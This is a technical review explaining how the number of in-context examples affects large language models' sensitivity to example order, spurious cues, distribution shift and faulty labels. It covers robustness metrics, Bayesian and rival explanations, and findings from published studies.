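# How the number of in-context examples affects the robustness of large language models

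## What are in-context examples, and what counts as robustness?

In-context learning is a way of getting a large language model to do a task by putting solved cases of that task into its prompt. A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues; the prompt is the text that a user gives it. The solved cases do not change the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, so their effect ends with the prompt. A prompt for sorting film reviews might look like this:

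> Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect ending. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: I laughed from start to finish. Sentiment:

The text breaks off where the answer belongs, and the model continues it. In the formulation of Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, the model scores every candidate answer and the highest score wins:

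predicted answer = the y in Y that maximises P(y | C, x)

Here x is the new review, Y is the set of allowed answers, and C is the rest of the prompt: k solved examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), and sometimes a written instruction. The number k is the shot count, and the film prompt has k = 2. Since the score depends on C, changing the examples can change the answer, even if a human reader would ignore the change. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any use of earlier text to predict later text, such as following instructions or playing a role. Most research uses it only for solved examples followed by a new case.

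The practice became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the model with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit (few-shot). Usually 10 to 100 fit, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. This limit is called the context window, and it grew quickly in later models. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) used windows of up to 80,000 tokens and prompts with some 2,000 examples, and *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that some models can now process millions of tokens.

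The number of examples that fit in a context window depends on their length. The banking queries that Bertsch and colleagues used, each a customer's message with its category, average about 27 tokens. A window the size of GPT-3's holds roughly 75 of them, and an 80,000-token window holds roughly 2,900. Their dialogue summaries average 168 tokens, so the same windows hold only about 12 and 475.

Papers tend to call a prompt few-shot if it has up to about 20 examples and many-shot if it has from about 50 to several thousand. These ranges are conventions, and some of GPT-3's "few-shot" prompts had enough examples to count as many-shot. Papers also differ in whether they count examples per class or in total. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) lists both. Its banking queries fall into 77 categories, so one shot per class means 77 examples in total (k = 77).

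### Four kinds of robustness

Robustness has no agreed definition, which Kumar and Mishra (2025) describe in *Robustness in Large Language Models* as an obstacle to comparing studies. Their survey lists seven dimensions of robustness, from resistance to deliberate attacks to fairness under stress. It formally defines robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" when someone perturbs the input or draws it from a different distribution. The "or" matters because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question is stable but not correct.

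With in-context examples, four kinds of disturbance need to be considered separately. One is reordering or reformatting the examples without changing their content, which should not change a robust model's answers. In the film prompt, an experimenter could put the negative review first, or write "Label:" instead of "Sentiment:". Bertsch and colleagues tried a more drastic reordering, sorting long prompts so that all the examples with the same label were grouped together.

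Some changes that look like formatting also carry information, though. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) compared bare labels ("0" and "1") with labels that name a feature of the text (such as "short" and "long"). On average, the GPT-3 models they tested used a feature more when the labels named it. Such labels give the model a hint, so it is reasonable for its answer to change in response.

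A different problem is the spurious cue, a feature that goes with the answer in the examples but does not determine it in the task. The feature that does determine it is called the core feature. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted spurious cues. They added the word "movie" to the examples with one sentiment label, then added it to test reviews with the opposite label. A model that has taken "movie" as a sign of the first label gets those reviews wrong.

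In a subtler test, Si and colleagues used only film reviews as positive examples and only restaurant reviews as negative ones, so topic predicted the label exactly as well as sentiment did. They then tested the models on cases where topic and sentiment disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. A counterexample is such a case included in the prompt with its correct label. The original prompt doesn't determine which feature is spurious, because that depends on what the user wanted.

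Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the examples in the prompt and the cases the model has to solve. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested this with examples from one collection of film reviews, SST-2, and test cases from another, Rotten Tomatoes, and then swapped the collections. The task is the same for both collections, but the source of the text differs. Researchers also use the term for a difference between a prompt and the model's training data. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) distinguishes the two and calls the mismatch between examples and test case "query shift".

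Finally, faulty examples have wrong labels or an unbalanced mix of labels. The film prompt would be faulty if its second review were labelled "positive", as would a longer prompt with nine positive reviews and one negative. It is less obvious how a robust model should respond to these examples. Lampinen and colleagues point to cases where models answer accurately even though the examples contain random answers, and suggest that the models may be recovering a task from their training. Relying on training in this way would help a user who mislabelled an example by mistake, but frustrate one who wants the model to follow unusual labels.

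The categories partly overlap. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) tests distribution shift using science questions with wrong answers, on the grounds that wrong answers contradict the patterns in the training data. Test reviews with the word "movie" planted in them are also a shift away from the prompt. But one kind of robustness does not guarantee another. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) found that with very many examples, accuracy stops depending on the style of the prompt but remains sensitive to distribution.

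### Spread across orders and example sets

Suppose an experimenter draws M different sets of k examples and runs each set in P different orders. Write a(i, j) for the accuracy with set i in order j, and SD for the standard deviation. Two measures, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Order Matters*, separate the effect of the order from the effect of the set:

order sensitivity = (1/M) × Σᵢ [SD of a(i, 1), …, a(i, P)]

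selection sensitivity = (1/P) × Σⱼ [SD of a(1, j), …, a(M, j)]

Order sensitivity is the spread over the orders of one set, averaged over sets, while selection sensitivity is the spread over sets for a fixed order, averaged over orders. When the sets contain different examples, "the same order" needs a convention, such as sorting every set by one rule (for instance, by label and then alphabetically) and applying the same shuffle to each.

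A small case with two sets and three orders shows the arithmetic.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| Set B | 70% | 74% | 78% |

Set A's scores average 84, with one score 4 points below the average, one equal to it and one 4 points above. The squared differences add up to 32. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of scores, gives 16, and the square root is 4. Set B has the same spread around its average of 74, so order sensitivity is 4 points. Selection sensitivity is calculated down each column, where the order is the same but the set differs. The two sets are 10 points apart in every order, so each is 5 points from their average. The squared differences add up to 50, and dividing by 1 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. In this case, changing the set affects the scores more than changing the order.

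Some software divides by the number of scores instead, which would give 3.3 and 5.0 points from the same table. With ten sets and ten orders, the results of the two conventions differ by only about 5%.

Some papers report a single standard deviation that mixes several sources of variation. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests shot counts from 0 to 32 with ten fixed prompts at each nonzero count. Its standard deviation reflects the choice of examples, their order, and the random sampling of the model's output.

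A standard deviation describes typical spread, and a user who is stuck with one prompt may care more about the bad end. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy over a stated collection of prompts:

worst-case accuracy = the minimum of a(i, j) over all i and j

In the table it is 70%. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) instead find the worst result for each query over eleven equivalent wordings, then average over queries. This is stricter because the worst wording can differ from query to query. They report win rates, where 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.2% on average, 54.9% with the best wording of each query and 9.4% with the worst. Either kind of worst-case score can only stay the same or fall as an experimenter tries more prompts, so two worst-case figures are comparable only if both come from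 the same number of variants.

### Flips that cancel

All of these measures except the case-by-case minimum start from accuracy over a whole test set, and that can stand still while individual answers change. The flip rate counts the changes directly. For N test cases and two prompts with the same meaning,

flip rate = (number of cases where the two prompts give different answers) / N

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly, and reversing the order of the in-context examples makes 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, but the flip rate is 20%. Worst-case accuracy is 80% if it means the lowest accuracy under any one prompt, and 70% if it means the share of reviews labeled correctly under both orders.

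Accuracy cannot change by more than the flip rate. High accuracy also limits the flip rate. If two prompts each score 95%, the model is right under both on at least 90% of cases, so at most 10% can flip. Extra examples that raise accuracy therefore lower this limit by arithmetic alone.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studied multiple-choice questions with reordered answer options, suggests that the link between flip rate and accuracy is not only arithmetic. The two had a rank correlation of −0.95, and the association held even where the ceiling had no effect. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. A low flip rate still does not prove high accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

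Flips that cancel out also occur in recent models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of exam questions. GPT-4.1 scored 78.0% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro without the added text, and adding it did not change the model's overall accuracy. But its chance of answering an individual question correctly rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points, after correcting for noise from repeated sampling. In the worst-hit tenth of the questions, it fell by 19.7 points. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, with changes about half as large.

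The added text in this experiment was padding, so the figures don't measure the effect of shot count, but they are a good reason not to treat a flat accuracy curve as evidence of stable answers. A small shift can also mislead. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, GPT-4.1's average shift was only 1.0 points, but it answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

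### Accuracy on shifted cases

For spurious cues and distribution shift, the usual comparison is between two sets of test cases:

shift gap = accuracy on cases like the examples − accuracy on shifted or perturbed cases

Tang and colleagues found that the planted word "movie" cut the accuracy of GPT-2 large, a small, older model, from 63.5% to 22.0% on one set of film reviews. This gap of about 41 points is extreme. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model was following the cue.

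A gap can also be negative. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Mistral-7B, prompted with a few examples, scored 65.9% on SST-2 film reviews and 80.1% on Yelp reviews, a gap of −14.2 points. The Yelp reviews were probably easier. The shift gap includes both the effect of the shift and any difference in difficulty between the two test sets.

The gap can also widen while the model improves on shifted cases. If extra examples raised accuracy from 80% to 90% on familiar cases and from 70% to 74% on shifted ones, the gap would grow from 10 points to 16. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) reports a real example of a wider gap without worse performance on shifted cases. It compares in-context learning with fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further on the task,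 using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, as the reference dataset and 15 other datasets as the shifted cases. The best fine-tuned model roughly tied with the best in-context model on the shifted questions but beat it by more than 10 points on SQuAD, so the fine-tuned model had the wider gap.

One remedy is to ask whether accuracy on shifted cases is higher than accuracy on familiar cases would lead one to expect. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) gives the formula:

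effective robustness = accuracy on shifted cases − β(accuracy on familiar cases)

The function β comes from a line fitted to many models' results on the two test sets. In the invented case, the longer prompt scores 74% on shifted cases. If models that score 90% on familiar cases usually score 76% on shifted ones, the prompt's effective robustness is −2 points. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), a study of image classifiers, adds relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted cases (here +4 points), and counts a method as improving robustness only if both measures are positive. The longer prompt fails this test because its effective robustness is negative. A paper that reported only accuracy on shifted cases would call the same prompt more robust, so it's hard to interpret "more robust" unless the paper names its measure.

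## Why might the number of examples change robustness?

The most developed explanation treats in-context examples as evidence about which task the prompt contains. Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed it in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way. They start from the fact that ordinary documents tend to keep to one pattern. A short biography goes from name to nationality to occupation, so a network must recognize that the text is a biography to predict its words well. A prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" isn't a natural document, but the step from name to nationality explains it better than other patterns do, and GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

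### Examples as evidence

Each candidate pattern amounts to a rule for getting from an input to an answer. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each rule before any examples arrive. In this account the prior comes from the training text. For two rules A and B, Bayes' theorem turns learning into multiplication:

odds of A over B after k examples = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₖ

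Lᵢ is the likelihood ratio of example i, its probability under rule A divided by its probability under rule B. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log-odds after k examples = log prior odds + log L₁ + … + log Lₖ

If the examples favour A on average, the log-odds grow in proportion to k. The prior adds only a fixed amount, so enough examples outweigh any prior that gives A a nonzero probability. The learner answers a new case by averaging the predictions of all the rules, weighted by their current probabilities.

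Xie and colleagues proved that a learner of this kind ends up with the right rule as k grows, provided mainly that each example carries enough information about the rule to outweigh the confusion from joining unrelated examples. Joining them causes confusion because it produces sequences that are unlikely in ordinary text, such as "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Longer examples carry more information, so they meet the condition more easily.

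They also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, on about 10 million tokens of artificial text that followed five patterns. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with their length. When the training text had only one pattern, extra examples made no difference. The models also failed on prompts that followed a pattern absent from the training text, as expected of a learner that gives that pattern a prior probability of zero.

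### How fast the evidence builds up

In real models the evidence grows more slowly than k. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe it with a power law:

log-odds after k examples = b + γ × k^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount between 0 and 1. With α = 0 this is the ideal learner again. With α = 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence. The probability that the model follows the new rule traces an S-shaped curve, which crosses 50% at

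k* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tasks that conflict with the model's default behavior, such as sorting financial sentences by sentiment with the label names swapped. The formula describes averages over many prompts better than single prompts.

The S-shape affects every kind of robustness because a given shift in log-odds changes the probability less when it is already near 0% or 100%. Suppose an irrelevant change to the prompt lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1. At the crossing point, the probability falls from 50% to 27%, but at log-odds of 4 it falls only from 98% to 95%. Extra examples can therefore make answers more stable even if the irrelevant change still lowers the log-odds by as much. For the same reason, once the examples strongly favor a wrong rule, the wrong answers it produces are also harder to change.

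But a good fit doesn't establish that the mechanism is Bayesian. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a curve from Bayes' theorem and compared it with three curves that do not assume Bayesian learning. On artificial text, they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve had the smallest error, 4.9% of the average value, against 6.2% for the next best. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, though, its error in fitting the data was 16.3%, and the others' ranged from 16.0% to 16.8%. Arora and colleagues conclude only that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning.

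### What the examples can and cannot rule out

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, give an example of a prompt that leaves the task ambiguous. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit two rules, naming the capital and naming the largest city, which give different answers for the USA. Adding more countries whose capital is also their largest city would not show which rule applies. Adding "Australia → Sydney" shows that the rule is the largest city, because Australia's capital is Canberra.

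The same reasoning applies to a spurious cue. Take a prompt in which the positive film reviews tend to contain the word "movie" and the negative ones don't. The core rule predicts the label from sentiment, and the cue rule predicts it from the word. Suppose the learner allows for 5% label noise, so each rule gives the label it predicts a probability of 95% and the other label 5%. When the rules predict the same label, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the odds between them don't change. A correctly labelled counterexample, such as a negative review containing "movie", has a ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of the core rule.

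Suppose the learner starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the cue rule, and each counterexample shifts the odds towards the core rule by a factor of 19. After one counterexample, the cue rule is still ahead by about 5 to 1. After two, the core rule is ahead by 3.6 to 1, and after three, by 69 to 1. If the learner allowed for 20% noise, each counterexample would shift the odds by a factor of only 4, so it would take four to put the core rule ahead. A mislabelled counterexample cancels out a correct one.

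So for cues, k matters because it affects how many counterexamples the prompt contains. If the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time and the experimenter picks examples at random, the chances of including counterexamples are as follows.

| | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterexample (0.9^k) | 66% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| Two or more, enough to put the core rule ahead | 5% | 49% | 99% |

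If the cue agrees with the label in every example, adding more examples does not help. The model can then follow the core rule instead of the cue only if something else favours that rule, such as the model's prior or a label that names the feature.

Adding examples can increase reliance on the cue if none of them are counterexamples. Suppose the learner considers a third rule, guessing at random. Each example in which the cue and the core feature agree multiplies the odds of the cue rule over guessing by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Eight such examples turn odds of 100 to 1 in favor of guessing into odds of 1.7 to 1 in favor of the cue rule. A model might therefore follow the cue more as k grows from zero, even though the odds between the cue rule and the core rule stay the same.

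Distribution shift raises the same difficulty. If two rules differ only on reviews from one website, examples from another website cannot distinguish them, so the model's choice between them depends on its prior. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) describes a trade-off in the shape of the prior. A relatively large share of unusual tasks in the training data helps a model identify the right task when the test tasks differ from those in training, but it makes the model generalise worse if the training data is limited.

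### Why order should not matter to an ideal learner

The order of the examples cannot affect the odds above, because multiplying the same factors in any order gives the same product. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the same examples is equally probable. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), only the "multiset" matters, meaning which examples occur and how often. Conversely, a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, any predictor that treats its data as exchangeable behaves like a Bayesian learner with some prior over hidden rules.

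An ideal learner of this kind therefore has an order sensitivity of zero at every k, so any order effect is a departure from the ideal. Layout can still influence it, because an instruction or template can count as evidence about the task. Tong and colleagues derive an upper limit on this influence that falls exponentially with k, except when prompts attach a different wrong instruction to each example.

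When Xie and colleagues gave one of their small transformers the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, its accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points. This is evidence against exchangeable Bayesian learning, in which the order of examples doesn't matter, but not against every Bayesian account. Order carries information in ordinary text, so a learner with an accurate prior over documents might be right to give recent examples more weight.

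Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a way to test for exchangeability without shuffling the data. A model receives 50 outcomes of a trial, coded 0 or 1, and predicts the probability that the next is 1. It then generates further outcomes one at a time and predicts again. The generated outcomes contain no new information, so the prediction should stay the same when averaged over many generated continuations. This is the martingale property. A model must have it to be treating the data as exchangeable, but having it doesn't rule out sensitivity to order.

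They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. With 50 real outcomes and 25 invented ones, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent with 100 invented outcomes. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly violated it on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

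The failures on long continuations are the weaker evidence because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a model with a small chance of going wrong at each step will probably go wrong somewhere. At 1% per step, the chance is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. The failures on numbers and symptoms are harder to explain this way, since those continuations had only 50 and 40 steps.

Another test measured how uncertainty changes with k. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty about the rate of 1s should halve when the number of outcomes quadruples. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to halving.

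### How far from Bayesian?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, replied that such results refute exact Bayesian prediction but are compatible with approximately Bayesian prediction. They measured a model's distance from the ideal as the number of extra bits needed to encode the next symbol with the model's probabilities instead of the ideal ones. After 256 zeros and ones, the lightly smoothed predictions of Qwen2.5-7B required 0.020 extra bits, and those of the 14-billion-parameter version required 0.011.

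They also traced the order effects to how transformers represent position. Small transformers they trained without any position information had practically no order effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at each example cut the variance across orders about 21-fold, with only a slightly worse prediction score. But the same change was very damaging in a task where the first example had a special meaning.

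It is less clear whether order effects should shrink as k grows. Chlon and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which position affects the answer only through an average over all the examples. The limit on the order effect is then proportional to 1/√(k−1), so it halves from 5 examples to 17 and again from 17 to 65, if the other quantities in the formula stay constant. But when they measured Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answering factual questions from 3 to 60 passages of evidence, the spread across orders grew with the number of passages. Although passages of evidence are not solved examples, the result shows that averaging over more items doesn't always reduce order effects.

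In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used coin flips to test whether models give each observation the right weight. Every model they tested leaned towards heads before it was given any flips. Three flips brought a large improvement, but even 100 did not remove the bias completely. They attribute most of the models' deviation from Bayesian behaviour to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

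In a further test, the coin's probability of heads dropped from 75% to 25% after 50 flips. The models' predictions fitted those of a Bayesian learner that multiplies its old counts by a factor γ slightly below 1 before adding each new flip (this γ is unrelated to the one in the power law). If models discount solved examples in the same way, adding more examples has a limited effect. If γ = 0.95, the weights of all the examples add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, however long the prompt is. The last few examples would always have the most influence, so order effects would persist at any k. A counterexample followed by 50 other examples would keep only 8% of its weight. However, older flips were less informative in this test, so the result doesn't show that models discount examples when nothing has changed.

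In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found less support for the idea that models update correctly. They gave seven Llama and Qwen models 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%. Putting all the flips into one prompt changed the results, mainly for the small models. A model that overreacts to evidence needs fewer counterexamples to give up a cue, but a short run of misleading examples will also affect it more.

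### Copying and gradient descent

Two rival accounts do without a prior over rules. One is that the model looks for examples similar to the new case and copies their answers. Transformers have a known component for the simplest version of this, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely. A looser version is a weighted vote:

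score of answer y = sum of w(x, xᵢ) over the examples with answer y

The weight w is larger for examples that resemble the new input x. Statisticians call this a kernel smoother, and *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) notes that it resembles attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of a text.

Such a vote can treat cues very differently from the way a Bayesian learner does. Suppose again that the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time, and that the new case is a negative review with the cue for "positive". Suppose also that an example's weight is multiplied by 4 if it has the same cue as the new case, and by 2 if it has the same core feature. A balanced prompt of 100 examples then gives the following votes.

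| Examples | Shared with the new case | Weight of each | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Cue only | 4 | 180 for positive |
| 45 | Core feature only | 2 | 90 for negative |
| 5 | Both | 8 | 40 for negative |
| 5 | Neither | 1 | 5 for positive |

The wrong answer wins by 185 to 130, and by 1,850 to 1,300 with 1,000 examples. The Bayesian learner would have abandoned the cue long before then, because ten of every 100 examples are counterexamples. Copying does better if the matching is sharper. With multipliers of 40 and 20, the five examples that share both features decide the vote, and the right answer wins. More examples then help because they make a close match more likely. The chance of having at least one example that shares both features is 18.5% at k = 4, 56% at k = 16 and 96% at k = 64.

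The other rival explanation is implicit gradient descent. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts its weights in small steps that reduce its errors. On this account, a transformer's layers carry out an equivalent process on a small temporary model while they process the prompt, and the transformer's own weights stay fixed. Theorists have shown that suitably built transformers can do this, but that doesn't establish that large language models do.

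In the simplest case, where the temporary model is linear and starts from zero, a single step produces the weighted vote just described. If the cue, core feature and label are all coded as +1 or −1, this step gives the cue 0.8 times the core feature's weight, because the cue agrees with the label in 90% of examples and disagrees in 10%. When the two conflict, the core feature narrowly determines the prediction, but the cue would determine it if its values were only 12% larger. Later steps shift weight from the cue to the core feature, provided that the prompt contains counterexamples. Reliance on the cue therefore depends on both k and the number of steps the network's layers can carry out.

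The three accounts make these predictions as k grows:

| | Order | Cue that usually agrees with the label | Shifted test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference | No effect at any k | Reliance ends when counterexamples outweigh the prior | Accuracy rises if the examples single out a rule that also holds there |
| Copying | No effect unless position changes the weights | Reliance stays constant with loose matching, falls with close matching | Accuracy rises only if some examples resemble the test case |
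| Gradient descent | No effect if every step uses all examples; later ones count more if each step uses one | Reliance falls with more steps, and extra examples alone may not reduce it | Accuracy rises if the fitted formula also holds there |

Copying has some experimental support, because Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy on long prompts held up well when most examples could not attend to one another. It cannot be the whole explanation, since "Polish" appears nowhere in the prompt about Marie Curie. Chlon and colleagues also tested Qwen models on sequences of four possible symbols. After a single symbol, the models assigned up to 68% of the probability to symbols that had not yet occurred, whereas pure copying would assign them none. But coin flips and symbol sequences have no inputs to compare, so they hardly test the idea that models look for similar cases. Copying remains a plausible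 explanation for classification with a few fixed labels.

Chlon and colleagues found evidence against the gradient descent explanation using prompts made of number pairs that roughly follow a straight line. Gradient descent on squared error, run to convergence, gives the single best-fitting line, while a Bayesian learner also accounts for uncertainty about that line. With four pairs, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were closer to those of the Bayesian learner than to those of gradient descent in 95% of cases, by an average of 0.65 bits. With 16 pairs, the advantage fell to 0.15 bits. These results are evidence against a learner that fits one line and ignores its uncertainty, but they may not rule out a more elaborate form of gradient descent.

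Results on unfamiliar tasks are also hard to explain as gradient descent, which should be able to fit a new rule as readily as an old one. Xie and colleagues' small transformers failed on new patterns, and Azizian and Hasan cite three studies in which in-context learning extended to unfamiliar numerical tasks only to a limited degree. The mechanism may also vary. Arora and colleagues cite experiments on small models in which the learning algorithm seemed to depend on the task, the size of the model and the stage of training.

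## Do more examples make a model less sensitive to their order and layout?

Early experiments suggested that more examples do not make a model less sensitive to their order and layout. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and had it classify others as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four reviews and ran each set in all 24 orders. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. In a prompt with one negative and one positive review, accuracy was 88.5% with the negative one first and 51.3% with the positive one first.

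### Recency and majority-label bias

Zhao and colleagues traced these swings to biases in which answers the model favours. Recency bias makes the model tend to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, and majority-label bias makes it tend to repeat answers that are frequent in the prompt. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, recency bias outweighed majority-label bias, and the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. On factual questions with four examples, the model gave the last example's answer 16.1 percentage points more often than that answer was correct, compared with 8.5 points for the first example's answer.

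These biases usually push all the predictions for a given prompt in the same direction, which makes them correctable. With one film-review prompt, the model called far too many reviews positive. Requiring a probability of 68% for "positive", instead of the usual 50%, would have brought accuracy to 94%. Finding that threshold takes labelled test cases, so Zhao and colleagues proposed an estimate that needs none, called contextual calibration. It replaces the test input with something empty of content, such as "N/A", and divides by the probabilities that the model then gives:

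calibrated score of y = P(y | C, x) / P(y | C, "N/A")

If the model rates "N/A" as 61.8% positive, calibration sets the threshold for labeling a review positive at 61.8%. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and usually made accuracy vary less between example sets.

Adding examples helped less reliably. Zhao and colleagues tested up to 16 examples and found that the variance stayed high, but they drew new sets of examples for this test, so the results mix sensitivity to selection with sensitivity to order. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation fell between one example and eight on three of six classification tasks and rose on the other three. On AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, it fell from 6.3 points to 2.6. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 2.7 to 5.8. Each standard deviation comes from only five example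 sets, so it is itself uncertain by about a third.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of order by running all 24 orders of four examples through GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. On film reviews, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy varied little across orders on this task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation was 7.3 points when it classified sentences as subjective or objective. Orders that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another, and the rankings of orders for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.05.

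Lu and colleagues then added more examples to the prompts, sampling up to 24 orders for each number of examples. Accuracy rose, but the spread in accuracy between orders stayed wide and sometimes grew. They concluded that order sensitivity was probably a fundamental problem of in-context learning, regardless of the number of examples. This test was limited evidence for such a broad conclusion because it used only GPT-2 models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters and a context window of 1,024 tokens.

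The error analysis by Lu and colleagues partly supports the account of Zhao and colleagues. With most of the bad orders, the model gave one label far too often. But when Lu and colleagues calibrated the largest GPT-2 on two-example prompts, accuracy rose while the variance between prompts remained high. So a bias towards one label doesn't fully explain the effect of order.

### From ten examples to a thousand

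Bertsch and colleagues later used longer context windows to test the conclusion of Lu and colleagues with many more examples. On five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels, they shuffled the examples in each prompt three times and counted the predictions that changed. On every dataset, the share of predictions that changed was less than half as large with 1,000 examples as with 10, though some sensitivity to order remained.

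Higher accuracy may account for part of the fall, because two orders that both give mostly correct answers can't disagree often. The version of Llama-2 with the 80,000-token window gained 36.8 points of accuracy on average between 10 and 1,000 examples. It reached 88% on the banking queries of Banking-77, where two orders with that accuracy could disagree on at most 24% of cases. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from a real loss of sensitivity to order. Users get steadier answers either way, but only a real loss of sensitivity would also help on tasks where accuracy stays low.

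The choice of examples also mattered less as their number grew. Bertsch and colleagues compared random examples with examples retrieved for each test case using BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. On Banking-77, retrieval added 51.5 points with one example and 4.9 points with 1,500. Retrieval helps so much with one example because a single random example comes from the right one of the 77 categories only about once in 77 tries. A random set of 1,500 has about 19 examples per category, so it nearly always contains something relevant. Random and retrieved prompts also become more alike as they grow, because large sets from the same pool overlap and BM25 falls back on random examples when it runs out of matches.

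*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B). It compares 64 random examples with 64 examples picked for relevance, variety or difficulty, on 18 datasets. The picked examples were significantly better than the random ones in only 18 of 216 comparisons. They helped more often on classification tasks, where they were significantly better in 13 of 60 comparisons.

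The same work also tests order on classification tasks. The average score was 53.9% with the examples in random order, 53.4% with those most similar to the test case first, and 53.9% with them last. This is good evidence that sorting by similarity doesn't help in a long prompt, but weaker evidence about order sensitivity, because an average over many runs can stay the same while individual orders score differently. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) measures the spread in scores over five random orders of the same examples and also finds it low in long classification prompts, though worked reasoning examples behave differently.

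### Grouping by label

These tests all ordered the examples randomly or by similarity. Bertsch and colleagues also tried a deliberately difficult order on Clinic-150, a collection of user requests with 151 labels, by placing all the examples with the same label together. This made very little difference in short prompts, since ten random examples usually have ten different labels. With 1,169 examples, or nearly eight per label, grouping lowered accuracy by 25.7 points.

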